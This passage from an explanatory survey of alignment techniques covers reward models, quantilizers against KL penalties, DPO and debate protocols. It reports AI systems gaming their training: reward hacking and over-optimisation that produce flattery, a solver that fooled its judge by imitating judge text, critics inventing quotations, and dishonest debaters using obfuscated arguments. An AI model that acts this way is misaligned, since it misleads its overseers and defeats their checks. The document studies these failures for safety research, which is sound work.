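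Cost also mattered. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, roughly as much as the $25 of computing for an Atari game. Unlike the size of an exact assistance game, the number of comparisons didn't depend on listing every goal a person might have.

These features can't fully explain the success, because they predate it. The formula dates from 1952, and by 2012 several groups had trained agents on human comparisons in much simpler settings. Christiano and colleagues say their main contribution was scaling the approach to deep neural networks. They worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, which could pay for raters and computing, and language models soon provided a product whose outputs people could compare. With the same money, assistance games might have advanced sooner. Still, the reward model produced results in its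 first paper with a few hours of human work per task, while researchers took nine years to apply assistance games to a problem as large as building a house in Minecraft.

Christiano and colleagues also wrote that their method could be seen as an assistance game in which the human can only state preferences. That description is fair, but their algorithm would work just as well if nobody had defined assistance games, so it doesn't count as building on them.

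## Why did a KL penalty spread further than quantilizers?

A reward model is most reliable on behaviour like the examples its raters compared, and exploiting its errors on other behaviour is called reward hacking. Quantilizers and the KL penalty both guard against this by keeping the optimiser close to a base policy, such as a language model before reinforcement learning. Quantilizers have the stronger guarantee, but developers put the KL penalty into the standard recipe for training chatbots.

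Suppose a base policy picks at random among 1,000 equally likely plans. One plan is a disaster that does 1,000 units of hidden harm, and the rest do none, so the base policy's expected harm is 1 unit. The proxy reward wrongly gives the disaster a score of 10, against 0 for every other plan. A maximiser therefore always picks the disaster and does 1,000 units of harm.

### Picking at random from the top

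Jessica Taylor of MIRI defined the q-quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A q-quantilizer ranks the base policy's actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and samples one of those in proportion to the base policy's probabilities. At q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser. At q = 0.01 it picks among ten of the 1,000 plans, with ties broken at random. It chooses the disaster one time in ten, so its expected cost is 100.

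Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the base policy and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction and scales up the others by 1/q, so Q(a) is never more than P(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

Σ(a) Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ(a) P(a) × c(a)

The expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the base policy's. This is 10 times at q = 0.1 and 100 times at q = 0.01, the figures given in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result. The bound holds even if the designer doesn't know what the cost is. For example, the cost can be the amount by which a proxy overrates an action. If that amount averages k under the base policy, the quantilizer's true utility is at least its proxy utility minus k/q.

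Quantilizers are optimal in that they have the highest expected utility of all policies that satisfy this bound for every possible cost. If a policy's probability for some action a is above P(a)/q, and that action is the only costly one, the policy breaks the bound. So each action's probability is capped at P(a)/q. A quantilizer gets the most utility under this cap by giving the best actions their maximum probability first, until the probabilities add up to one.

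Taylor's quantilizer is a precise form of "satisficing", which means settling for a good enough result. A common objection to satisficing is that an agent could get such a result by building a maximiser. A quantilizer is unlikely to do this if its base policy hardly ever does.

Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler method with almost the same guarantee. It draws n answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. An answer a can be returned only if it is among the n samples, which has probability at most n × P(a), so the expected cost is at most n times the base policy's. With n = 100, the chance that the disaster is among the samples is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 9.5%, and the expected cost is about 95. Best-of-n is the closest thing to a quantilizer that people have used in practice. But they can use it without having heard of Taylor's proof, so it doesn't count as building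 on quantilizers.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, called quantilization one of the best innovations in AI safety and regretted that it had received so little attention. Carey thought one reason was that researchers weren't clear about which problem it solves better than other methods do. The answer depends on what the proxy might be missing:

- If the hidden effects can only be harmful, and there is no limit on how harmful, quantilizers have the best guarantee.
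- If there is a limit on the hidden harm from any action, the designer might as well maximise the proxy or imitate the base policy, whichever has the better guarantee.
- If the hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

The last case may be common. Suppose people's ordinary choices cause, on average, 50 units of hidden harm and 50 units of hidden benefit through long chains of events, so imitating them produces no net harm or benefit on average. A quantilizer at q = 0.01 could multiply the harm by 100 and keep none of the benefit. Taylor recognised this weakness, and Carey thought it ruled out quantilizers for a fully general autonomous agent, though perhaps not for narrower tasks.

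Long tasks are another problem for quantilizers. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps at q = 0.1, it can make a particular sequence of steps 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base policy, so the bound on expected cost grows to 10 billion times the base policy's expected cost. Quantilizing once over ten-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but then the agent has to rank whole plans.

The factor also stays at 10 if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step, but steps can also be harmful in combination. In one of Taylor's examples, a program buys or sells one share every minute while another computer records each choice as a bit and eventually runs the resulting file. A million trades could encode a dangerous program even though no single trade is unusual.

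### The best policy under a KL penalty

A KL penalty is a charge of β for each nat by which the policy π departs from the base policy π₀. The policy then maximises

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π‖π₀), where KL(π‖π₀) = Σ(y) π(y) × ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here y is an answer and r(y) its reward. The optimum has a closed form, which takes four steps to derive:

1. Define a new policy π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z. The constant Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to one.
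2. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(y) = β × ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β × ln Z.
3. Substitute this for the reward in the objective, which becomes β × ln Z − β × KL(π‖π*).
4. The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same. So the best policy is π*.

The optimal policy therefore multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. In the example with β = 1, the disaster's weight rises from 0.001 to 22.0, while the combined weight of the other 999 plans stays at 0.999.

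| Policy | Chance of the disaster | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.1% | 1 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 1,000 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 100 |
| Best-of-100 | 9.5% | 95 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 95.7% | 957 |
| KL penalty, β = 2 | 12.9% | 129 |
| KL penalty, β = 5 | 0.7% | 7 |

A heavy enough penalty is safer than the quantilizer here, but only because the disaster's lead in reward is no more than 10. With a lead of 20, the cost at β = 2 would be 957 again. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the plans, so the size of the lead doesn't affect it. To choose β safely, a developer has to know how wrong the reward model can be.

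### Direct preference optimisation

The equation in step 2 can also be read backwards, as a way to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to simplify RLHF. Nobody can calculate Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels out of the difference:

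r(A) − r(B) = β × ln(π*(A)/π₀(A)) − β × ln(π*(B)/π₀(B))

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces d in the Bradley-Terry formula with this expression. The developer then uses the same loss as for a reward model, but adjusts the language model itself until the formula predicts the raters' choices.

For example, suppose training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. With β = 1, the difference is ln 4, and the formula gives A an 80% chance of being preferred. With β = 0.1, the same change gives only 53%. To reach 80%, the model would have to shift the odds between the two answers by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from the base policy, as it does in ordinary RLHF.

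A quantilizer doesn't allow this shortcut. It multiplies each answer's probability by either 1/q or 0 (apart from ties at the cut-off), so its probabilities show whether an answer passed the cut-off but not how good it was. Two answers in the top 1% get the same multiplier, even if raters always prefer one of them. The KL penalty's smooth formula has a weaker safety guarantee, but it keeps the information DPO needs.

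### Why developers could use the penalty at once

A language model already computes the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. To estimate the KL penalty for an answer, a developer subtracts the base model's log-probability for each token from the trained model's and adds up the differences. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then optimise the reward and the penalty together.

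The sum is also convenient for long answers. Ten steps with a divergence of 2.3 nats each total 23 nats, and e²³ is about 10 billion, the same factor as for quantilizing ten steps at q = 0.1. The KL penalty is no better at preventing small departures from compounding, but it penalizes their running total, whereas quantilizing each step has no such total built in.

Quantilizing by sampling takes little compute only when q is large. At q = 0.01 the agent needs about 100 samples for each answer, and at one in a million it needs about a million. A model trained with a KL penalty generates only one answer per query, because the optimisation took place during training. LessWrong's topic entry *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

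Quantilization isn't inherently much harder than ordinary optimisation. In a finite MDP whose hidden costs add up over the states visited, an algorithm can find the quantilizing policy in polynomial time. But the algorithm needs a full model of the task, which nobody has for conversation.

The KL penalty was also already in use before RLHF reached language models in 2019. Researchers used KL terms to keep reinforcement learning stable, and by 2017 Natasha Jaques and colleagues were using one to fine-tune models that generate sequences. RLHF could therefore use the penalty on language models without new theory or software. Quantilizers had an optimality proof, but no comparable product was ready to use them.

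### Large errors in the reward

The penalty doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. In the best-known measurements, from 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained policies against proxy reward models and used a stronger "gold" reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The proxy and gold scores drifted apart during training, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) recount in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. As the KL divergence from the base policy grew, the gold score rose and then fell, roughly along a parabola. This is called over-optimisation, and language models that show it tend to flatter users or pad their answers.

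Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether a KL penalty can prevent this depends on how common enormous errors are. Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Suppose a base policy gives a certain meaningless answer once in a billion times, and the reward model scores it at 1 million. A policy that gives this answer once in 10,000 times gains 100 in average reward. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only about 0.001 nats, so the penalty is negligible, and the true quality of its answers has hardly changed.

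They prove that such a policy always exists when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, with arbitrarily high proxy reward and arbitrarily low divergence. The penalty works much better if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. In that case, if true quality is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true quality rises without limit as β goes to zero.

A quantilizer at q = 0.01 could raise the frequency of the meaningless answer from one in a billion to at most one in 10 million. Kwa and colleagues also analysed a policy that, like a quantilizer, samples from the base policy and keeps only answers above some score. But if the errors have much heavier tails than true quality, the answers end up no better on average than the base policy's as the threshold rises, because nearly all the top scores come from errors.

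To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. They scored tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chatbot, and then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Most of the results looked light-tailed. Outputting their best sequence 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

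Light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause the over-optimisation that Gao's team measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't independent, and that answers the model overrates also have features people dislike. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### A base policy that only imitates

Both methods assume the base policy is safe. In practice, a chatbot's base policy is a model that learned to predict human text, and it can give some probability to things no sensible person would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* how a capable agent could exploit this.

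The theoretical base policy imitates trusted people by Bayesian prediction with Solomonoff's prior. For each hypothesis about how these people act, there is a slightly longer one under which they act the same way until some event E, then do whatever earns the most reward. If E has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. If the extra instructions take 20 bits, the base policy must give the longer hypothesis about a millionth as much weight as the shorter one. An agent can therefore wait for E and then pursue reward no matter how much it harms people, with a total KL divergence from the base policy of about 14 nats, however long it continues.

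More data hardly helps, because simple events will keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. With the same imitator, a quantilizer choosing its whole policy at q = 0.01 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most one in 10,000. But it too would rely on the imitator's probabilities rather than on what the trusted people would do.

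Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one copy of Mixtral, an open language model, played a teacher and another played a student. A separate model rewarded the teacher for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and the teacher had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, after which staying silent added little. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better in 89% of comparisons with the 20-nat teacher and in 85% with a 10-nat one.

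A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to make a behaviour certain only if the base model gives it a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the model was probably overestimating how often people do this. When they made the conversations longer without raising the budget, the silences were at least as frequent. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token. The experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, since Mixtral isn't an ideal Bayesian and the teacher's silence was only mildly bad.

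They don't blame KL divergence as such. If a base policy gives an action zero probability, any policy with a finite divergence from it must do the same. Some alternatives lack this property. Under a limit on total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event), the agent shifts probability only onto the actions with the highest value, even if the base policy is perfectly trustworthy.

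The proposed remedy is a different imitator that, like Cohen's earlier pessimistic agent, keeps a list of plausible hypotheses about the trusted people. It gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns, and assigns the leftover probability to asking a person for help. If the true description of the trusted people is on the list, any policy close to this imitator is at least as close to them. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

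### Penalties closer to the quantilizer's

The quantilizer's guarantee caps the ratio of any action's new probability to its old one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, so a very large ratio on one action may add little to the divergence. The chi-squared divergence, χ², lies between the two. It averages the squared difference between the ratio and 1, weighted by the base policy's probabilities.

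The example of the 1,000 plans shows how much this matters. For each of the three ways of measuring departure from the base policy, the table gives the highest expected cost that any policy could have without departing further than the quantilizer does at q = 0.01.

| Measure | The quantilizer's departure | Highest expected cost within that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 315 |
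| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 748 |

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrived at the chi-squared divergence by defining what makes a proxy reasonable. The proxy must be positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits, but it can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. They say reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to less true reward than the base policy gets. For example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes when cars drive in the usual way, but a policy trained to maximise it made commutes longer. The proxy in the 1,000 plans example would fail their test, because the only plan it singles out is the disaster.

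They prove that a chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a related bound by assuming the worst true reward that fits the correlation. Let ρ be the correlation, and let g be the gain in average proxy reward over the base policy. With both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the true reward improves by at least

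ρ × g − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

If ρ is 0.8, g is 1 and χ² is 2, the improvement is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the policy diverges further, so that χ² is 5, the bound falls to 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and no longer rules out reward hacking. This result builds on the penalty approach and gives a rule for setting the penalty's strength from an estimate of the correlation.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compare the states that the two policies reach, not just the actions they choose in each state. This matters for a car because one unusual turn of the wheel can take it off the road. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and RLHF, penalties on the states reached led to more true reward than penalties on actions alone, and chi-squared penalties often did better than KL penalties. A later method from Liu and colleagues did better than Laidlaw's in the worst case across five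 environments.

The drawback is that in a large task, researchers can only estimate how often a policy visits each state. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train another neural network to estimate the divergence, and Liu and colleagues found that their method's robustness depended heavily on the accuracy of such estimates. A KL penalty on tokens needs only probabilities that the model already provides.

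### Doubting the reward instead

Another approach leaves the penalty alone and lowers the reward wherever the reward model might be wrong. A developer can train several reward models and see where they disagree. Hahami and colleagues imagine an adversary that may make the reward worse but pays a KL penalty for departing from the models' predictions. If both penalties use the same β, the reward to use in training is

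−β × ln E[e^(−r/β)]

where E averages over the reward models. When β is very large, this is the plain average of their scores, and when β is near zero it is the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). Developers had already tried the average, the minimum and a penalty on the variance as separate rules of thumb, and the formula covers all three.

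Suppose ten reward models score the 1,000 plans. Eight give the disaster a 10, two give it a 0, and all ten give every other plan a 0. The disaster's average score is 8, but with β = 1 its adjusted score is only 1.6. A policy with a KL penalty of the same strength then chooses the disaster 0.5% of the time, and the expected cost falls from 957 to about 5. This works only because two models gave the disaster a low score. Models trained on similar data can share a mistake, and if all ten gave the disaster a 10, its adjusted score would still be 10.

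A good enough reward model might make the KL penalty unnecessary. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a reward model against an opponent that found high-scoring answers by best-of-n sampling. The model learned to score those answers low relative to answers from a reference policy, while still predicting the human comparisons. On a standard summarisation test, best-of-n summaries beat human ones 39.2% of the time with the new reward model, up from 32.0%.

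They then trained a language model on this reward without any KL penalty. It moved far from the base policy, but its summaries were still about as good as those from leading methods, or better. This suggests that a KL penalty can exclude good policies merely because they are unusual. But the evidence comes from summaries and film reviews, where a strange answer does little harm.

### Training recipes in 2025 and 2026

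The KL penalty remains common, though some developers now limit it or leave it out. In June 2026, Hahami and colleagues still described it as part of standard RLHF. Developers often train image generators with one too. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that without a strong enough penalty, a model rewarded for legible text in its pictures produced noisy images with blurry backgrounds. A constant penalty prevented this but slowed learning.

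Their solution applies the penalty only where the reward looks suspicious. Two other reward models score each batch of images, and the penalty falls on images that the main reward model ranks much higher than the others do. Penalising about 10% of the images was enough to prevent reward hacking in their tests. They also replace the base policy from time to time with a recent copy of the model in training. This lets the model keep improving, but a series of small, permitted changes can take it far from where it started.

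Some recipes for training models to reason have no KL penalty. DAPO, a 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, leaves it out because a model has to move far from its starting point to learn to write long chains of reasoning. DAPO trains on maths problems and uses a program to check the answers, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. A checker can still be wrong or incomplete, and dropping the penalty removes one limit on how far the model can move from its starting point to pass the check.

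## How was debate extended from an ideal game to later protocols and experiments?

A reward model learns from people's comparisons, but people can't reliably compare answers they don't understand. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed using a second AI system to help them judge. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most useful true information. One debater's win is the other's loss, so a developer can train both by having a model play against itself. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

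### A debate about prime numbers

Suppose two debaters are asked how many primes there are from 1 to 16. The answer is 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but one debater, the prover, says 7. The judge can add and can tell whether a single number is prime, but has no time to check all 16. The prover therefore has to split each claim in half, and the other debater, the critic, picks which half to pursue.

| Range in dispute | Prover's claim | How the prover splits it | Critic's pick |
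|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 primes | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 primes | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 primes | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 prime | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so the prover loses. Hiding the extra prime elsewhere would not have helped the prover. The halves must add up to the total, so if the total is false, at least one half is false too. If the prover had said 6 and split it correctly, the critic could not have won. The full tree of possible debates has 16 end points, and this debate reaches only one. For a count of the primes up to a trillion, the critic would need only 40 picks.

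Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, to work out which problems debate could settle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such a judge can settle the problems in the class P. If an AI system supplies a solution to check, the judge can settle those in NP. Each further round of objections adds a level of the polynomial hierarchy, the series of classes that begins with P and NP. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate with perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

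The proof is short because any problem in PSPACE can be rewritten as a debate. The answer is yes exactly when the prover can force a win, by choosing a first statement, then a further statement for each possible reply, and so on, so that the judge always says yes at the end. Shannon's perfect chess machine uses the same backward reasoning, starting from checkmate instead of a judge's verdict. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

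They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the lying one had to commit to a false digit in advance, and 74.4% if the lying one could change its answer during the game.

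### The assumptions of the ideal game

The PSPACE result depends on several idealisations, most of which Irving and colleagues discussed themselves:

- Both debaters have unlimited computation and play perfectly.
- The judge answers the last, simple question correctly. Real people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe.
- Nothing is random. If a debate is about a simulation with random events, a dishonest prover could choose events that are each plausible but lead to a wildly improbable outcome.
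- Training finds the best strategies. Debaters might instead learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies, and then start lying again.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a series of dishonest tactics they found in debates between people about physics problems. They could counter most of them by changing the rules. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was convenient. They countered this with cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has continued. With computationally unlimited debaters, cross-examination extends the PSPACE result to NEXP, a class that is probably larger.

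But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that there is a flaw but neither can find it. In the prime-counting debate, the critic always knew which half contained the lie. A dishonest prover could instead claim that a 617-digit number is prime because it has no prime factors below some number X and none between X and the number itself. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but the critic would have to factor it to say which half of the argument is false.

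The problem extends beyond factoring. In the physics debates, a dishonest debater would pick a plausible subclaim with about a 50% chance of being true if the main answer was wrong, argue that it supported the answer, and then do the same for the subclaim. The result looked much like an honest argument with many steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate could be trusted only for arguments small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to survive a few.

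### Debaters with limited computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. In the simplest version, the prover writes out every step of its work, the critic points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The critic can find any flaw by reading through the steps. The amount of human judgement needed stays the same however long the work is.

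The drawback is that the prover has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. To count the primes up to a trillion by checking each number, it would have to write out a trillion checks, whereas the original game needs only 40 rounds.

The same paper also allows for judges whose answers vary at random. Suppose an AI system, the prover, is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study as flawed and predicts that 75% of people would agree. If the critic objects, the judge asks a sample of people, and the prover wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. This works if small errors in such predictions can't add up to a large error in the final answer. A constant K measures how sensitive the answer is to these errors. The number of judgements needed grows with K² but doesn't depend on the length of the work. It is still far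 from practical. With K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, though a tighter analysis could presumably reduce this.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to debates that follow a single branch. An estimator replaces the critic, and it doesn't have to find the lie:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
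2. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
3. The prover picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down in turn.
4. At the last level, a human judgement settles the remaining claim.

The prover earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error if the prover correctly names the error's direction. At each level before the last, the protocol measures this error by comparing each estimate with the estimates one level below.

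Suppose a dishonest argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator rejects the conclusion but gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and the prover earns very little.

An honest prover has the same difficulty if its conclusion needs all ten subclaims. A dishonest estimator can reject the conclusion while giving each subclaim 90%, and the prover can expose only a small error. The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. For ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion depends on what most studies found and two thirds of them support it, ρ is only 4, however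 many studies there are. If the prover has only an unstable argument, the protocol rejects it even when it is correct.

The theorem shows that a good estimator exists and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, though the bound grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim per level. But the proof builds the estimator with a procedure that nobody can run, because every step uses the correct answers. A developer would have to hope that ordinary training finds something similar.

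The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found it, corrected the definition of stability and became co-authors. They then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). In this protocol, the critic either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors or picks a subclaim to pursue.

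Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. A critic that picks one of the 66 at random therefore has a better than one in four chance of picking a false subclaim, without knowing which ones are false. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, the critic wins by pointing out that a single mistake would overturn it.

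The chances multiply from level to level. With three levels of this kind, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a lie, so about 190 debates would expose it with 95% probability. A full search would have to cover 99³ claims, or about 970,000. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking questions, because it would need roughly ρ^d questions for d levels of sensitivity ρ. This lower bound is on the number of questions to the judge, so it doesn't depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard for computers.

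### Experiments with human and AI judges

Most experiments use a plain exchange of arguments instead of these protocols. Many compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system or person argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong in half of the cases, and the judge can ask questions.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) recount in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that early results depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2022, short debates about long reading passages did not make human judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, debate helped when skilled people argued about a text hidden from the judge, but not when GPT-4 argued. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) also hid the text in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Selecting more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants,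 who argue without an opponent, made them less accurate. This supports the idea that an opponent makes persuasion safer.

When the text is hidden from the judge, debaters can easily be useful by quoting it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) criticises this as an artificial barrier that accounts for most of the favourable findings. Results without hidden text have been mixed. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a preliminary test on programming problems, they replaced the critic with a second one-sided argument. This made no clear difference to a larger judge and made a smaller one worse, so the critic's benefit didn't come merely from giving the judge more to read.

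Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, without hiding any text. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half of the participants started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

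| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. That would be a poor training signal for a system whose mistakes matter. The AI judges began with much better answers, so debate had less to correct. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy. In groups of similar AI judges, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it.

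These experiments measure how well a judge does after reading a debate, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Kenton and colleagues tested this kind of training on competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to write solutions, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether the final answers were right. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

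Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that imitated the judge or a critic. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The stable accuracy probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

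The critic also learned to exploit the judge. With no length limit, it won almost every debate by writing long critiques, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to 50 to 150 words. They think debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge, the critic began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy. In a similar experiment by another team, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Mathematics has clear right answers, and nobody yet knows whether the benefit carries over to questions that don't.

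### Repairing one assumption at a time

The theory developed in steps partly because the debate game has separate parts. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues described a protocol using three quantities: the debaters' computing time, the judge's computing time, and the number of questions put to human judgement. The 2018 game set no limit on the debaters' computing time. Adding one changes which problems debate can settle, but the test of success is still whether the honest side wins. AIXI, by contrast, loses its universality when it is made computable.

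| Protocol | Computation for honest debaters | Arguments it can handle | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, 2018 | Unlimited | Any problem in PSPACE | Honesty wins with perfect play |
| Doubly-efficient, 2023 | Little more than solving the problem | Those the prover can write out in full | Honesty wins, or is more likely to win if judgements vary at random |
| Prover-estimator, 2025 | Moderately more than the opponent's | Stable ones | Honesty pays on average over many questions |
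| Li and colleagues, 2026 | Enough for the prover to solve its own subclaims | Stable ones | Honesty wins on each question, given enough repeated debates |

Fixing one problem with debate sometimes created another. Limiting the debaters' computation at first meant giving up short debates that follow a single branch. Recovering those meant giving up the guarantee on individual questions, which was not restored until 2026. But each paper could state exactly what it had given up, so later researchers knew what to recover. They could also borrow tools from complexity theory, where others had studied competing provers in the 1990s and introduced doubly-efficient proofs with a single prover in 2008. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) returned to a single prover for problems that depend on human judgement.

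The assumption of an unbiased judge has been much harder to remove. The theorems treat human judgement as the standard of truth, allowing at most for random variation, so they can't represent a mistake that most people share, which asking more people wouldn't fix. Even a correct verdict may not be enough, because a debater can influence the judge by how it selects and frames true evidence, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out.

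Training is the other large gap. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that theory should put learning at its centre, and Kenton's results suggest why. A critic improved only slowly, even when the researchers used the correct answers to reward it for convincing the judge of the truth. Their experiment used a solution and a critique of it, with no splitting into subclaims. It depends on the game that Irving and colleagues proposed but not on the PSPACE theorem.

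## What is gained by giving up exact optimality?

The later debate protocols kept the original test of success, but other theories weaken the standard, for example by requiring only that an agent do tolerably well or that nobody can keep winning money from it. A weaker standard can cover agents that people could build, though it usually supports weaker conclusions.

### Why most goals favour keeping options open

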